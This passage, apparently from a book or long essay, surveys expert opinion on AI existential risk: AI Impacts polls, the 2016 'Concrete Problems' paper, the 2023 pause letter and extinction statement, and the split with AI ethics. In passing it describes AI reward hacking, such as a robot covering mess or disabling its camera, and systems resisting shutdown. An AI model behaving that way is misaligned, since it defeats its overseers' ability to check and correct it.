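Only the 20 Fellows who answered "never" gave replies that bear on danger, because a machine that is never built can't do harm. The other 60 replies are compatible with any level of concern.

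Bostrom had asked about harm in his own survey with Müller, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They wanted to find out how opinion was distributed, given that some people feared superintelligence and others dismissed it as science fiction. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Dafoe and Russell relied on the survey's results for the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and reported that more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. But only 29 of the 100 had answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people, and "on balance bad" covers much milder outcomes than extinction. The results were therefore limited evidence about concern, though better than Etzioni's.

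Dafoe was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute noted this when it announced the reply, but his short biography in the magazine mentioned only Yale. A reader might reasonably discount his opinion of Bostrom because of this affiliation, but not his main point, which anyone can check by reading the poll's single question.

Etzioni's article had also quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologized to Bostrom, who accepted, and apologized again in print. Etzioni still thought that he and his critics differed on many details. They may have differed less than his headline implied, since he told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a horizon of 50 or 100 years. He mainly denied that the matter was urgent.

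### The worry restated as engineering

A few months before Etzioni's article, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had tried a different way to win over the field. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and their running example was a robot that cleans offices.

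"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a negative side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or switch off its own camera (reward hacking). Its owners can't check every decision it makes, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should try out new mopping techniques, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). And what it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). The paper mentioned the fear of superintelligence but said people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and vague.

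A graduate student could run an experiment on any of these problems and submit the result to an ordinary conference without having an opinion on existential risk. In Hurford's terms, the paper spent hardly any weirdness points. It also offered a way around one of the three stages at which a warning can fail, because researchers could act on part of the warning without believing the rest.

But none of the five problems on the list is specifically about a capable system that hides its aims or resists being switched off, which is the step that makes the original argument frightening. The robot's mistakes are the sort that a company could find and fix after the first accident. Someone could spend a career on reward hacking and still consider talk of extinction absurd, so the growth of this research doesn't show how many of the people doing it accepted Bostrom's conclusion.

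### The surveys since 2016

AI Impacts has asked researchers directly about that conclusion. In 2016 Grace's team wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and about a fifth replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created* reports that the result was immediately controversial. Hardly anyone was talking about catastrophe from AI at the time, and the people who ran the survey were worried about it.

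They have repeated it three times, with almost identical questions.

| When asked | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or something as bad | Even odds of machines outperforming people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 20% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from the question about "extremely bad" outcomes. From 2022 the team also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the last two medians come from that question. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that Baobao Zhang and colleagues had found a median of only 2% with a similar question.

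The 2023 survey came a few months after the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, and for the first time Grace's team invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the team reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. According to AI Impacts' summary, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

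AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 came from people who belonged in the sample. Across three versions of the extinction question, 51% answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more.

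It would be easy to report that fear of extinction doubled in a year, since the median on the general question went from 5% to 10%. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. The 51% figure suggests that it only just reached 10%. The mean barely moved. It was 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and 18.3% in 2024. (It is so much higher than the median because a minority of respondents give very large figures.)

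The researchers also disagreed about what to do. When asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. But 72% wanted more safety research, which is much broader agreement than there is about extinction.

Other recent polls use looser definitions of disaster. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" included a loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% thought it very plausible, and another 33%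 somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, though the largest group saw malicious use by people as the main danger. Even a random sample of 103 people could be off by 10 percentage points.

These polls are hard to reconcile with the claim that no serious expert worries about existential risk from AI, but they don't show that the experts agree. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that many of the premises remained hotly contested, although some sceptical observers had partly changed their minds.

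### What a median of 5% is worth

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them seemed to come from a "doomer" perspective. To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

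He is right about some of the questions, but the effect on the headline figure is probably modest. Suppose a researcher sees a 75% chance that anyone ever builds such a machine, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone does. The overall risk from that route is then 3.75%. Only people who think such machines nearly impossible would end up far below 5%. The extinction question does not assume that anyone will build one. It asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause extinction or something similar, and the median answer was also 5%, although anyone who found the idea silly could enter zero.

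A subtler version of the objection, and a harder one to answer, is that asking about extinction suggests it is a real possibility, so people who would never have raised it themselves may feel obliged to give it a few per cent. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Ananya Karanam of University College London, a member of the team, wrote up the result as *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

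That title goes too far, for much the same reason as Etzioni's headline did. Researchers who worry more about other risks may still think extinction likely enough to guard against. The AI Impacts respondents ranked their worries in much the same way. In 2024, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% saw it in a powerful AI with badly set goals. Both surveys suggest that most AI researchers' main worry is something other than extinction, but only AI Impacts asked how likely they think extinction is.

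The probabilities may still not mean very much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed in *AI Impacts Survey* that many people gave extinction a 10% chance without reporting "extreme" concern, which he found contradictory. This may be partly because the concern question covered only the next 30 years, and respondents may not have thought hard about either answer. Dietterich doubted that most of them had done a careful risk analysis. In another study, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, people who first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave odds of extinction nearly a million times lower. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who believed in a tiny risk would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%.

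The other worry is self-selection, which can greatly skew a survey's results. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate beforehand was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure for a similar question. To limit the problem, Grace's team wrote to people individually, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and offered payment. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. In 2022 Grace also varied the logos on the invitations, using Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, AI Impacts or none, and response rates hardly changed. This was not a careful experiment, but it gave no sign that people sympathetic to MIRI were overrepresented. In the later journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare had responded at similar rates.

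Her best evidence is that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. They can hardly have joined the survey to promote a cause. The large number of such respondents helps rebut the charge that the survey sampled only believers, but their estimates are much less valuable as testimony about AI and should not sway a listener much.

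Some critics suspected that AI Impacts' funding biased its surveys. The group has taken money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Grace answers that she has little reason to please anyone because money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objected that the team had left out AI ethics conferences, which raises the separate question of whether the people who build AI are the right experts to ask.

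Grace herself calls the numbers rough estimates and says that the experts' predictions are often inconsistent. Their median date for machines that outperform people at everything has moved 19 years closer in eight years of surveys. AI experts are also not always ahead of other forecasters on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that the median expert on a panel in spring 2026 expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median "superforecaster", chosen for a record of accurate predictions in any subject, said 2028. Grace does claim that people used to say nobody in AI was worried, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax, and that her surveys show this to be false. She is right about the surveys, and showing that some experts are worried requires much less accuracy than estimating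 the risk would.

### Unfamiliarity and low concern

If so many respondents had never thought much about the subject, sceptics may be unconvinced because they don't know the arguments. Krueger had that impression of his colleagues. Field tried to measure this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Another 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that had funded the survey.

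Field asked the experts he surveyed how well they knew various terms, including "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the step in the argument where almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid shutdown. Only 21% said they knew it fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match his results.) The people who knew such terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

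Field found that some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, while a second cluster saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", has described a similar split between an engineering approach, which starts from the faults of existing systems, and a philosophical one, which starts from the limiting case of very advanced systems. Yet 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that those risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have believed both.

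He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. That could be true, but scepticism and unfamiliarity would also be linked if nobody had ever changed their mind. For example, 30 of 100 researchers might find the danger plausible from the start, while 70 don't. People read more about dangers they find plausible, so 18 of the 30 might study the safety literature, but only 7 of the 70. If the literature changed nobody's mind, 72% of those who know it would still be worried, compared with 16% of those who don't.

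Field's sample makes this a real possibility because it includes safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of the job they chose. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents did not know the term, but 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation.

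Even if reading the literature did cause the worry, that would not show that the worry was justified. Astrologers know far more astrological terms than astronomers do, but this is not evidence for astrology. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the concepts of ordinary machine learning. A sceptic can therefore argue that if engineers are calm because they don't know safety research, safety researchers might equally be worried because they don't know engineering.

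A fairer test would choose at random who learns the arguments. Field included a small one, in which each participant was randomly given one of four short texts: Russell on alignment, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and he could not show that any text had more effect than the others. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the case. But only 87 people reached the final questions, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes does not make someone familiar with the literature.

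## Spring 2023: the same warning from different speakers

Over ten weeks in the spring of 2023, people of very different standing warned the public that AI might destroy humanity, and drew very different reactions. At the end of March, reporters and the press secretary in the White House briefing room laughed at one version of the warning. Two months later, the British prime minister replied respectfully to another. The speakers' standing may not be the only reason for the difference, because the claims, the demands and the public mood had also changed. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable chatbot model, on 14 March, and millions of people were trying such systems for the first time.

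### From the pause letter to the briefing room

The Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, issued the first warning, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It dated the letter 22 March but released it on the 29th. The signers asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. They listed several dangers, from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, but did not use the word "extinction". In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it was not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on products already in use.

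Business Insider reported 1,125 early signers of the open letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio also signed, as his research institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The total later passed 31,000. Few signers worked at the leading AI companies, and researchers in AI ethics soon published a hostile reply.

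Eliezer Yudkowsky did not think the letter went far enough. He published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) in TIME magazine, also on 29 March. He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a falling limit on the computing power anyone could use. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he thought other countries should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

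Yudkowsky's allies disagreed about whether his TIME article would help. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader expected it to cost AI safety credibility with people who took the problem seriously but still wanted to use AI. Another thought that an extreme demand could make moderate ones look more reasonable. A third said that so many people were now talking about the danger that one man's reputation no longer affected all of theirs. Much later, in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one contributor said that potential donors were annoyed when urged to fund AI safety, because they took the term to mean stopping AI altogether. The contributor guessed that the article was a big part of the reason. These are anecdotes and guesses, but they show that people who agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger were already worried about his effect on their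 own credibility.

On 30 March a reporter raised both warnings with Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary. He began with the pause letter, which he credited to a thousand "of the world's smartest people", and asked whether the government would regulate AI (White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). She gave an ordinary policy answer about principles the administration had published in October and a "comprehensive process" under way.

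The reporter said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was predicting that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this "does not sound good". People in the room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, and she complimented him on his delivery. When he asked whether the claim was as crazy as it sounded, she referred again to the comprehensive process, and a little later said that the administration took the matter very seriously. After more laughter, she thanked him for the drama. The next reporter introduced a question about an American journalist detained in Russia as "a little more serious".

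News sites treated the exchange as entertainment. Mediaite ran *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*, and the Independent ran *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023).

### Hinton leaves Google

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google, where he had worked for a decade, so that he could speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. According to Neuron Makers' *The Warning*, an online history that recounts the episode secondhand, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did.

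By the reasoning about hit rates and false alarms in the first section, this was stronger testimony than another article by Yudkowsky. A listener could learn little from Yudkowsky's alarm in 2023, because he had been alarmed for about twenty years and would very likely have been alarmed anyway. Hinton had changed his mind about work he knew better than almost anyone, and he had given up a senior job to talk about it. But his change of mind was mainly about timing. Decades of research on how neural networks learn qualified him to judge how soon they might outperform people. It did not give him the same authority on whether such systems would turn against people or whether anyone could stop them. (He was still warning the public in 2026.)

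Other events kept the subject in the news that month. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the risks were serious enough to require government intervention. He and two colleagues then proposed an international safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

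### A sentence that many people could sign

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its best-known statement. The signers said in 22 words that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that the statement was short because he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the specific risks and remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He thought a list of 30 policies would have diluted the message. Signers did not have to accept any particular probability, date, mechanism or law, so someone who put the risk at 1% and opposed every bill in Congress could sign in good conscience, as could someone who put it at 90%.

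"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had won over researchers in 2016 by leaving out extinction. Hendrycks's statement addressed extinction and little else. In Hurford's terms, the signers spent their weirdness points on one strange claim and didn't have to defend airstrikes or a theory of superintelligence as well.

Hendrycks also wanted to make it easier for people to speak up. In the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the center said it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in AI had such concerns but mentioned them only in private, so even their colleagues believed there were only a handful of "doomers". He called the statement a "coming-out". In *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), the announcement for readers who already followed AI safety, the center said it hoped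 to bring existential risk further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can express in public without seeming extreme.

The order in which people signed also mattered. Hendrycks's team first showed the sentence to a few very prominent experts, including Hinton, and then took it to the big AI companies, where some employees signed it. The Singularity Institute may have lost endorsements because each prominent person was waiting for another to go first. Hendrycks's team avoided this problem, and by May 2023 nobody at an AI company had to be the first respectable person to mention extinction.

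More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the signers included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's review in 2012. Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig, also signed, as did specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Ray Kurzweil signed too. In 2012, Karnofsky had looked for public support from Kurzweil for the Singularity Institute and found none. Yann LeCun and the leaders of Meta, where he worked, did not sign.

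The 350 signatures are not independent pieces of evidence, because the later signers had seen the earlier names and many of them knew one another. But if Hendrycks was right about what people had been saying in private, most signers had formed their opinions before they saw the list, and their signatures showed how widespread the worry already was in the field.

The New York Times, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC all covered the statement. Vincent wrote for Australia's ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". In its press release headline, the center called the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose described it in similar terms. Both went further than the statement, which listed the dangers together as priorities without saying they were equally large.

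Some journalists were particularly suspicious of the company heads. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested in its headline that the statement might be "more of the same hype", and pointed out that nobody had carried out the pause the March letter called for. The chief executives' signatures helped put the statement on front pages, but also let sceptics describe it as a message from Big Tech, even though a small charity had written it and professors had signed it first.

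### The White House changes its tune

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and said his government was "looking very carefully at this". In June his government announced a summit on AI safety, which took place that November. The American reaction was more dramatic, by the account the Center for AI Safety gave in its *AI Safety Newsletter* a week after the statement. Only a few months earlier Jean-Pierre had laughed at the idea of extinction, the center wrote, and now the Biden administration was calling for research on it.

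The center's evidence was one paragraph in the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). It lists "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among several long-term risks that are hard to quantify and need more research. This was an official acknowledgement of the risk, but the administration published the plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it.

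Hinton's resignation is not a likely cause either. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, says on its page for the plan (2023) that officials reused text from the 2016 and 2019 plans and revised it after an internal evaluation and a request for public comments. They probably did much of that work before Hinton left Google, and may have done some of it before the laughter. The officials who wrote the plan also had a different job from the press secretary who was answering a joke, so the White House may not have changed its mind.

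### Whether the names made the difference

The three public warnings differed in several ways at once.

| Released | Speakers | Danger | Demand | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Over 1,000 signers, including Bengio, Musk and Wozniak | "Profound risks", from propaganda to loss of control | A six-month pause on the largest training runs | A routine policy answer in Washington, and no pause |
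| 29 March | Yudkowsky | Everyone dies | An indefinite worldwide halt, enforced by airstrikes if necessary | Laughter, then the same policy answer |
| 30 May | Over 350 signers, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three AI companies | A risk of extinction | Priority, with no measures named | A respectful reply from Sunak |

Yudkowsky's article and the May statement, which are usually compared, differed in almost every respect. Yudkowsky predicted extinction as a near certainty and wanted governments to accept some danger of nuclear war. The signers of the statement only called extinction a risk, and a politician could agree with them without political risk. By May, the public had also had two more months to get used to GPT-4. According to a poll the center cited, 61% of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future.

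The briefing on 30 March makes a better comparison, because the same reporter put two warnings to the same official within a couple of minutes. Rising public attention can't explain why one got a straight answer and the other got a laugh. What the reporter said could still explain it, since "everyone will die" is more startling than "profound risks". How he said it probably also played a part, since the transcript records the first laughter just after he asked whether mass death sounded good.

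Yudkowsky's low status is a poor explanation for this laugh, because the reporter never named him and called him only "an expert" from an institute with a serious-sounding name. Listeners wouldn't have learned from the question that he had no degree or had written Harry Potter fan fiction. Some reporters may have recognized the quotation, but nothing in the transcript suggests that anyone laughed at him rather than at the claim or the joke. If Hinton had predicted in March that literally everyone would die, and the same reporter had asked the same question, the room might well have laughed too.

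The pause letter also fits the status theory poorly. Its signers included a Turing Award winner and two of the most famous people in technology, and they made a specific demand, yet no company paused. Fortune (2023) reported on the day the letter came out that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. The May signers had higher standing within AI, which may have helped them to be heard and perhaps believed. But they asked for nothing specific, so nobody tested whether their standing would have got them a costly policy.

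Status plausibly still mattered in Sunak's case, because a prime minister can more easily tell voters that he is listening to Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies than to someone who wrote a magazine article. But Sunak could hardly have ignored those companies in the spring of 2023, whatever they were saying.

### Experiments on the messenger

Researchers can separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message by giving people the same words under different names. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a warning of extinction from AI. Ideally, it would randomly attribute one text to Hinton, to the head of an AI company, to an unknown writer, or to nobody. As in Huber and colleagues' test with the finance manuscript, the unattributed version would show whether a famous name makes people more likely to believe the text or an obscure one makes them less likely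 to.

The closest substitute is an experiment on AI and the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, recruited a sample of 2,142 people that was representative of the United States and registered their hypotheses in advance. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read a short text about either the environmental benefits of AI, such as more efficient buildings, or its costs, such as the electricity that training consumes. Half of these texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5, and the texts moved the ratings by these amounts:

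| Text | Journalist | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +20.7 | +20.4 |
| Costs | −30.4 | −28.4 |

Switching from the text about downsides to the text about benefits moved opinion by about 50 points, whereas switching the messenger moved it by 2 points at most. The texts about downsides also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, a statistically significant effect for both messengers. Brodeur and colleagues found a significant difference between the scientist and the journalist on only one outcome. People who read about the benefits were somewhat keener on an AI-enabled fridge if the text came from a scientist. With more than a dozen outcomes and two kinds of text, about one such result would be expected by chance alone.

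This is good evidence that the message mattered much more than the messenger in that study, but it is weak evidence about Yudkowsky and Hinton. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on the authority of science, and neither messenger was famous, eccentric or trying to sell anything. Readers may also accept a fairly ordinary fact, like how much electricity a data centre uses, from any respectable source, but they have more reason to ask who is talking when someone predicts the end of the world.

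The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, tested the effect of warnings about extinction by showing people existing videos and articles about AI. Even brief exposure made them more aware of the risk. A CNN segment featuring Stephen Hawking did especially well. Some readers credited his reputation for genius, but most of the segment was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and a fluent speaker, and an article by the business channel CNBC that was mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects. Both items mentioned Musk, so his name can't explain the difference either. The study can't isolate the effect of status, because the items differed in length, format and content as well as in their speakers, but it gives a reason to doubt that a famous name is enough to make a warning effective.

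### Airtime and persuasion

In all these studies, the researchers showed participants the message. Outside a study, people first have to come across it, and status may have most of its effect at that stage. Suppose an essay by an unknown writer reaches 20,000 people and convinces 10% of them, or 2,000. The same essay by Hinton might reach 2 million and convince 11%, or 220,000. Hinton would have convinced 110 times as many people, almost entirely because of his larger audience. An experiment that showed both versions to equal groups would have to detect a difference of one percentage point, and might well miss it.

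The spring of 2023 partly fits this account. Reporters covered Hinton's resignation because of his reputation, and the extinction statement would not have been news with 350 unknown names under it. But Yudkowsky reached TIME and the White House briefing room without a degree or a university post. It helped that the pause letter's famous signers had already made the subject news and that he was replying to them. His claim was also extreme, and extreme claims are newsworthy whoever makes them, though the attention they attract may be the kind Jean-Pierre gave his.

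The evidence from peer review also partly conflicts with the environmental experiment. Vernon Smith's name made researchers only somewhat more willing to review the finance manuscript but had a large effect on their verdicts, so status mattered more after they had started reading. The contrast between a Nobel laureate and a novice was much sharper than the one between a scientist and a journalist, and reviewers had to judge quality, which a name can more easily influence. Judging whether AI might destroy humanity seems closer to the reviewers' task than to reading about electricity use, so it would be rash to assume from the environmental experiment alone that names add little once people are listening.

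Readers may also defer to experts who did not write the text. After the TIME article appeared, one forum member sent it to four friends who had no connection with AI or effective altruism. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that experts knew much more about it and that their worry justified slowing down. Another thought the danger made intuitive sense but found the article overwrought. The article's writer was one of the least credentialed people in the debate, and the first friend accepted his conclusion largely out of respect for the experts.

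### Why some people rejected the statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans surveyed agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who gave reasons for disagreeing, the most common reason, mentioned by 36%, was that other problems were more important. Climate change came up particularly often.

Those respondents make up about 9% of the whole sample, and some of them may have thought the risk was real. The sentence was about priorities, so anyone who ranked climate change higher had a reason to disagree even if they believed everything Hinton said. More eminent signers would not necessarily persuade them, because an expert on neural networks has no special authority on whether AI matters more than the climate.

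In Rethink Priorities' surveys, women were more inclined than men to expect harm from AI, and more supportive of both regulation and a pause. If the public discounted the warning because the people giving it are mostly nerdy white men, as some advocates have suspected, women should have been less worried than men.

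## The conflict with AI ethics over who counts as an expert

Some of the angriest objections to the warnings of spring 2023 came from people who had criticized AI companies for years. They belonged to AI ethics, a research field that studies the harm AI systems already do, especially to people with little power. In one of its best-known studies, from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. The programs were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women but for less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Other AI errors have cost people their state benefits, and mistranslated testimony has led officials to refuse asylum, as Ahmed (2023) recounts in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*

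AI ethics and AI safety researchers both want to restrain AI companies, but they ask different questions when a system does harm. When a hiring program turns down qualified women, a safety researcher tends to ask whether its designers gave it the wrong goal. An ethics researcher tends to ask whose past decisions the program learned from, who chose to use it, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sum up the difference as control versus justice. They also report a common complaint from engineers that a call for "justice" is too vague to build into a model.

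By 2023 the two groups were competing for the same reporters, officials and donors. Ethics researchers had documented harms to real people but saw hypothetical harms get the headlines. Safety researchers thought a danger to everyone alive deserved more attention, and that respected academics were making it harder to discuss by ridiculing it.

They also competed for the word "safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would include Buolamwini and Gebru's study, but people in the field often talk as if AI safety were narrower. How the term is defined has practical consequences. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the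 fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organizers said they did not mean to minimize present harms, which they thought other international and national bodies could handle better.

### The case against making extinction a priority

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in Noema magazine in the summer of 2023, was the most careful version of the critics' case. They thought extinction by a rogue AI was very unlikely but not impossible, and they were happy for some people to study it. They objected to making it a global priority, as the Center for AI Safety's statement had urged. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year and funders can't pay for everything. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so one frightening subject can crowd out the rest. Blake Richards, a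 computer scientist at McGill University, later gave the example of a politician who remembers only a few items from a meeting. Extinction will always be one of them, he argued, and it may displace a duller warning that the politician could act on, such as not to use biased models in mortgage decisions.

The remedies can conflict too. A ban on releasing powerful models openly might make a runaway system less likely, but it could also protect the largest companies from competition and make models harder for outsiders to inspect.

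Other critics distrust the warnings because saying that a company's product might end the world makes it sound extremely powerful, and attributing the danger to "AI" lets the managers who deployed it escape blame. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want to shift attention from the worst imaginable outcome to how AI is actually embedded in society. Many of those giving the warnings also had rich backers. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter.

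Knowing that a speaker's company has an interest in the debate doesn't help a listener much, because that interest could favor either side. A company might gain by advertising the power of its product or by persuading regulators that there is nothing extraordinary to regulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also warned in 2023 against letting speculation distract from more immediate problems.

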